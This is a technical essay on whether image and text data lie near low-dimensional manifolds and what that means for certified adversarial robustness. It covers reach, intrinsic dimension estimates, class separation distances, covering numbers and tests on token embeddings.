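The certificate also covers much smaller perturbations than the attacks on DiffPure allowed. At DiffPure's CIFAR-10 noise level of about 0.17, even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify an L2 radius of only about 0.65, at the 0.1% error rate used in 2019. An L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 1.74. So no smoothing certificate supported DiffPure's reported accuracy at that limit, and voting at the same noise level could not have certified the whole L-infinity ball.

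Like any other smoothing certificate, this one applies to a ball around a single input. It does not cover photographs outside that ball, even those on the same data manifold, no matter how many images the diffusion model was trained on.

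## Do real data lie near a manifold?

The tube result assumes that natural inputs lie on a set that a feasible number of points can cover. The usual reason for expecting this is the *manifold hypothesis*, which holds that high-dimensional data concentrate near a smooth surface of low dimension. Stated this loosely, the hypothesis is true of any finite dataset, because a smooth curve, which has intrinsic dimension 1, can pass through every image in it. A useful version must also limit how large and how contorted the surface may be.

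### A version that can be tested

*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) requires the manifold's k-dimensional volume to be at most V and its *reach* to be at least τ. The reach is the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, because the centre is equally close to every point on the circle. The two line segments in the plane have a reach of 1, because points midway between them have a nearest point on each. For the same reason, the reach of a dataset with several classes cannot exceed its separation radius.

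With the data scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1, the hypothesis is that some manifold within these limits has a mean squared distance of at most q from a random input. The test draws random inputs and reports one of two conclusions:

- some manifold with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C has a mean squared distance of at most Cq;
- no manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ has a mean squared distance of at most q/C.

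C is a constant that depends only on k. Both statements can be true at once, in which case the test can correctly report either one, so it doesn't give a plain yes or no for the chosen V, τ and q. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, add that the test can't be used in practice because the 2013 paper leaves out the values of key constants.

The number of samples it needs is of the order of N · ln⁴(N/q)/q², where

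N = V · (1/τ^k + 1/(qτ)^(k/2)).

The ambient dimension does not appear, which is the main attraction of the result. But for k = 20, V = 1, τ = 0.1 and q = 0.01, N is about 10^30, and the test needs more than 10^34 samples even without the logarithmic factor. A user also has to choose V and τ, and Koulakis and Seibold (2026) note in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* that these are rarely observable in realistic data. To calculate V and τ, they had to build their own image families by moving, rotating and scaling known objects in small steps.

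Even a favourable result would not be enough for the tube result, because it concerns only the mean squared distance to the manifold. If that mean were 0.01, up to 4% of inputs could still be more than 0.5 from the manifold.

### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

Most empirical work skips the test and estimates k from the distances between neighbouring data points. If data fill a k-dimensional region evenly, the number of points within distance r of an input grows in proportion to r^k. In 20 dimensions, doubling r multiplies that number by about a million, so an input's second-nearest neighbour is usually hardly farther away than its nearest. Let T₁ and T₂ be these two distances. The average of ln(T₂/T₁) is 1/k, so from n inputs we can estimate

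k ≈ n / Σ ln(T₂/T₁).

Suppose the ratios T₂/T₁ for four images are 1.02, 1.03, 1.05 and 1.10. Their logarithms sum to 0.193, so the estimate is 4/0.193, or about 21. In practice one would average over thousands of images.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) used a version that compares the distance to the m-th neighbour with the distance to each nearer one.

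| Dataset | Pixel values per image | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

All the estimates are far smaller than the number of pixel values, but they depend on m. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they roughly double as m increases from 3 to 20.

Pope and colleagues tested the method on pictures of dogs from an image generator in which only ten input numbers could vary. The estimates were close to 10. The method does less well at higher dimensions. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, let all 120 inputs of a similar generator vary and got an estimate of only 22 from 64,000 images. The true dimension may be below 120, since some inputs may have little effect, but 22 is probably much too low.

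Nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension assume an even density throughout the neighbourhood. When samples are few, the nearest neighbours are so far away that the neighbourhood extends past the edge of the data. The number of points within radius r then grows more slowly than r^k, where k is the true dimension, and the estimate is too low. Avoiding this takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with k, so *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* treats its own neighbour estimates as lower bounds. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the shortfall grows drastically with the true dimension.

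Estimates can also be too high. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to 698 pictures of a sculpted face. Only three parameters vary in these pictures, two for the camera position and one for the lighting, yet every estimate was above 3, and the highest was 25.7. For handwritten 1s from MNIST, seven of the eight estimates were between about 8 and 15, and the other was 85.

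Schulte and Rügamer also point out that a network layer whose outputs change at a bounded rate cannot raise the dimension of the data passing through it. Yet neighbour estimates of its dimension rise in the early layers of image classifiers, so at least some of those estimates must be wrong. They suggest that the estimates largely reflect how evenly variance is spread over different directions. A dimension of about 20 for CIFAR-10 is a reasonable working figure, but it is not a measured property of the photographs, as their pixel count is.

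### Flat approximations

Principal component analysis finds the flat surface of a given dimension that captures the most variance. Melamed and colleagues report that 98 components capture 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10. For MNIST, 86 components capture 90% and 153 capture 95%.

These numbers are much higher than the neighbour estimates because a curved surface of low dimension can extend in many directions. For example, when a bright dot slides along a row of 28 pixels, one number gives its position, so the images form a curve. But no flat surface with fewer than 27 dimensions contains them all.

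The flat surface spanned by the 98 components is still far from many images by the standards of adversarial robustness. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the total variance is about 3,072 × 0.25² = 192. The 98 components miss 10% of this variance, or about 19, so the root-mean-square distance from an image to the surface is √19, or about 4.4. With 216 components it is still about 3.1. A tube of radius 1.74 around either surface, wide enough for any L-infinity perturbation of 8/255, would exclude many of the images. A linear subspace therefore approximates the data manifold too poorly for a robustness proof, even if it is good enough for compressing images.

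### Pieces of different dimension

A single connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. Brown and colleagues argue that image datasets are better described as a union of separate manifolds with different dimensions. For instance, describing a handwritten 1 probably takes a different number of parameters than describing a handwritten 8.

Their test for separate pieces relies on a theorem that a continuous function cannot turn a connected set of codes into a disconnected set of images, so a single generator has to produce some images in the gaps between pieces. They trained one generator per class and compared them with a single generator given the same computing budget. Separate generators lowered a standard image quality score, where lower is better, from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Splitting the images at random instead of by class made the scores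 worse on both datasets.

This evidence is indirect, because a thin bridge of rare images between two classes would be almost as hard for a single generator to model as a true gap. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that some classes, such as 1s and 7s, may be connected. The results were less clear on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, separate generators did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images per class. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, random splits scored better than splits by class.

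The evidence for different dimensions is stronger, at least in relative terms. Neighbour estimates of dimension varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN, and much less between random subsets of the same class. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) goes further, arguing that most real data have branches and points where the dimension changes, and that "manifold" is therefore the wrong word for their low-dimensional structure. Some newer tests allow for this. *Testing Algebraic Complete Intersections* (2026) describes a variant of the 2013 test that replaces manifolds with solution sets of polynomial equations, which may have corners and crossings.

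The tube result still holds because it does not need a smooth manifold. The highest-dimensional piece generally determines how many points a fine cover needs.

### How far apart are the classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the closest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset. If the training images were the only natural inputs, the separation radius would be half that distance. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

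| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance | Half the distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

In all four datasets, half the distance between classes is larger than the usual attack radius. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when classes are separated this way, and conclude that the two goals do not inherently conflict on these datasets.

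The figures exclude a few images. In SVHN, Yang and colleagues removed three of 73,257, including a duplicated image with two labels. *OCCAM* (2024) looked for such duplicates in other datasets and found none in CIFAR-10, three among 20,000 images from CIFAR-100 and eight among 40,000 from ImageNet. Strictly, one duplicate with two labels makes the separation radius zero. A guarantee that allows a small share of exceptions, like those for localized distributions, can count the duplicate as one.

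The smallest distance between examples of different classes can shrink but never grow as a sample gets larger. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not the full distributions behind them. In MNIST, training digits from different classes are at least 0.737 apart, so the separation radius, which is half the smallest distance, is 0.369 for the training set. But the hand-edited digits of Tramèr and colleagues usually looked like a different digit after changes of at most 0.4. If those edited digits count as natural inputs, the true separation radius is at most 0.2.

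### How many images would a cover need?

The tube result also requires the certified radius r to exceed the covering radius δ, and the data are much less favourable to this condition. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024), which also uses L-infinity distances, reports that a nearest-neighbour classifier correctly classifies only 78.85% of Restricted ImageNet images. When it misclassifies a test image, the nearest training image belongs to another class. According to Yang and colleagues, a test image is always at least 0.224 from training images of other classes. A misclassified test image is therefore at least 0.224 from every training image, so δ must be at least 0.224.

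Two training images of different classes are 0.180 apart, so they can't both have correct certificates of radius 0.090 or more. No classifier can therefore give every training image the same certified radius r and satisfy r > δ on this dataset. Allowing larger radii for isolated images would help somewhat. The two papers may also have prepared the images slightly differently, but the gap between 0.090 and 0.224 is wide.

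To close this gap, δ would have to shrink by a factor of about 2.5. Since δ falls no faster than n^(−1/k), that would take about 80 million times as many images if k = 20. This estimate is optimistic, because more images would probably also bring the classes closer together and lower the largest possible r.

A rough calculation gives the number of images needed to cover CIFAR-10's manifold with balls of radius δ. Suppose the images evenly filled a flat, k-dimensional cube with the same total variance as the real dataset, 192. A cube with sides of length W has variance W²/12 in each direction, so for k = 20 the sides are about 10.7 long. Let δ = 1 in the L2 norm, which is generous because every training image would then need a certified radius above 1. Dividing the cube's volume by that of a 20-dimensional ball of radius 1 gives at least 10^22 images, close to the number for the earlier 20-dimensional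 flat, whose sides were ten times the radius of the balls. The same calculation gives more than 10^14 images for k = 13 and more than 10^28 for k = 26, the lowest and highest estimates for CIFAR-10 in the table above. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ImageNet about 1.3 million.

Real images vary far more in some directions than in others, which could make the sheet much thinner and the number much smaller than 10^22. The geometric mean of the side lengths would have to be about six times smaller to bring the number down to a million. Curvature would tend to increase the number, because a folded sheet fits more volume into the same spread.

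Networks nevertheless classify new photographs well after training on such small datasets. Pope and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two dog breeds in generated images. The networks needed more examples as more of the image generator's inputs varied, but enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels per side made little difference. Ordinary accuracy therefore seems to depend on intrinsic dimension and hardly at all on ambient dimension. Robustness, however, fell as the codimension grew in the experiments with circles and planes, so good accuracy on test images is not evidence that the training set is a δ-cover.

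### Balls and tubes for text

A language model's input is a string of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. We cannot change a token by 1%, so neither a ball nor a smooth surface has an obvious meaning for these inputs.

One way to measure the distance between two texts of the same length is to count the tokens that differ. The ball of radius 1 around a text contains every text that differs from it in at most one token, which is about 5 million texts for a length of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257. Radius 2 adds about 12.5 trillion more. As with images, a classifier that is robust to one replacement at every text must give all texts of this length the same output, because at most 100 replacements turn any one of them into any other. Even around a sensible text, the true class may change after one replacement, since replacing "good" with "terrible" in a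 film review can reverse its meaning.

The alternative is to measure distance between *embeddings*, the vectors that a language model first looks up for each token. In a typical mid-sized model, each has 4,096 numbers. L2 balls and tubes make sense in this space, but nearly all the vectors in them correspond to no token. If a ball around one token's embedding is too small to contain any other token's, its certificate covers no other text and rules out only changes that an attacker limited to typing text could not make anyway. If the ball is larger, the tokens inside it may not have similar meanings.

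Bounds from random sampling do not depend on this geometry. They apply to text exactly as they do to images, provided there is some way to certify a text.

### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

Robinson and colleagues tested whether the token embeddings of four open language models look like points from a manifold. For each token, they counted the other tokens within distance r, for increasing values of r. On a manifold this count grows like r^k, so a plot of its logarithm against the logarithm of r should be a straight line with slope k. They rejected the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changed significantly at the 0.001 level. They also tested a looser model, a *fibre bundle*, in which the slope may fall as r grows but may not rise. This model allows for data whose dimension is higher at small scales, perhaps because of noise, than at large scales.

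In every model, some tests rejected the manifold hypothesis. A test at a level of 0.001 rejects a true hypothesis about once in 1,000 tries, so it helps to compare the rejections with the last two columns below.

| Model | Tokens | Rejections | Expected by chance | Tokens with p below 0.00001 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 4 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 4 |
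| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 4 |

Robinson and colleagues state that the smallest p-values they display account for multiple testing. If the p-values of individual tokens are not corrected in the same way, chance could explain most of the 195 rejections. It would not explain the 18 tokens with p-values below 0.00001, since fewer than two would be expected by chance. In that case, the tests give good evidence of irregularities at a handful of tokens and little evidence about the other 99.9%.

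The test also requires a guess about the reach, which Robinson and colleagues made by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. A rejection therefore rules out a gently curved manifold but not a sharply curved one. Robinson and colleagues expect prompts with irregular tokens to produce less stable responses, but leave testing this to future work.

They also argue that the estimated dimension varies too much between tokens for the embeddings to lie on a single manifold. At small radii, the middle half of the estimates for GPT-2 ran from 20 to 531, with a median of 389. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, traces these high values to a cluster of unusually short vectors near the origin. Two ordinary embeddings of length ρ in nearly perpendicular directions are about 1.4ρ apart, but each is only about ρ from the cluster. An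 ordinary token's nearest neighbours are therefore often in the cluster, at almost equal distances. By the formula above, a ratio of 1.002 between the two nearest distances gives a dimension of 500, whatever the true dimension is.

Quemy removed the shortest tenth of GPT-2's embeddings and reran the published test on 4,000 tokens. The median dimension at small radii fell from 507 to 41, and the share of tokens with a dimension above 300 fell from 82% to zero. The number of formal rejections fell only from 3 to 2. Quemy does not explain these rejections, but at a significance level of 0.001, about four in 4,000 tests would be expected by chance. The result removes most of the case against a manifold that was based on extreme dimensions. It does not show that the embeddings form a manifold, because failing to reject a hypothesis does not confirm it.

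All these tests examine a model's vocabulary table, so they don't address how whole texts are distributed or whether they have anything like a low-dimensional structure. The table contains each token once, however common it is, and its vectors are weights that the model learned. A finite table also has an exact dimension of zero, as Schulte and Rügamer point out, so the hypothesis can only mean that the embeddings resemble a sample from some surface.

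*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) accepts the objection to a single global manifold and assumes only that embeddings lie near a smooth surface within each small neighbourhood of related meanings. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) still assumes that one smooth, connected manifold contains every token embedding. Without a limit on the manifold's volume or reach, that part of the assumption holds for any set of token embeddings, because a smooth closed curve can pass through all 50,257 points.
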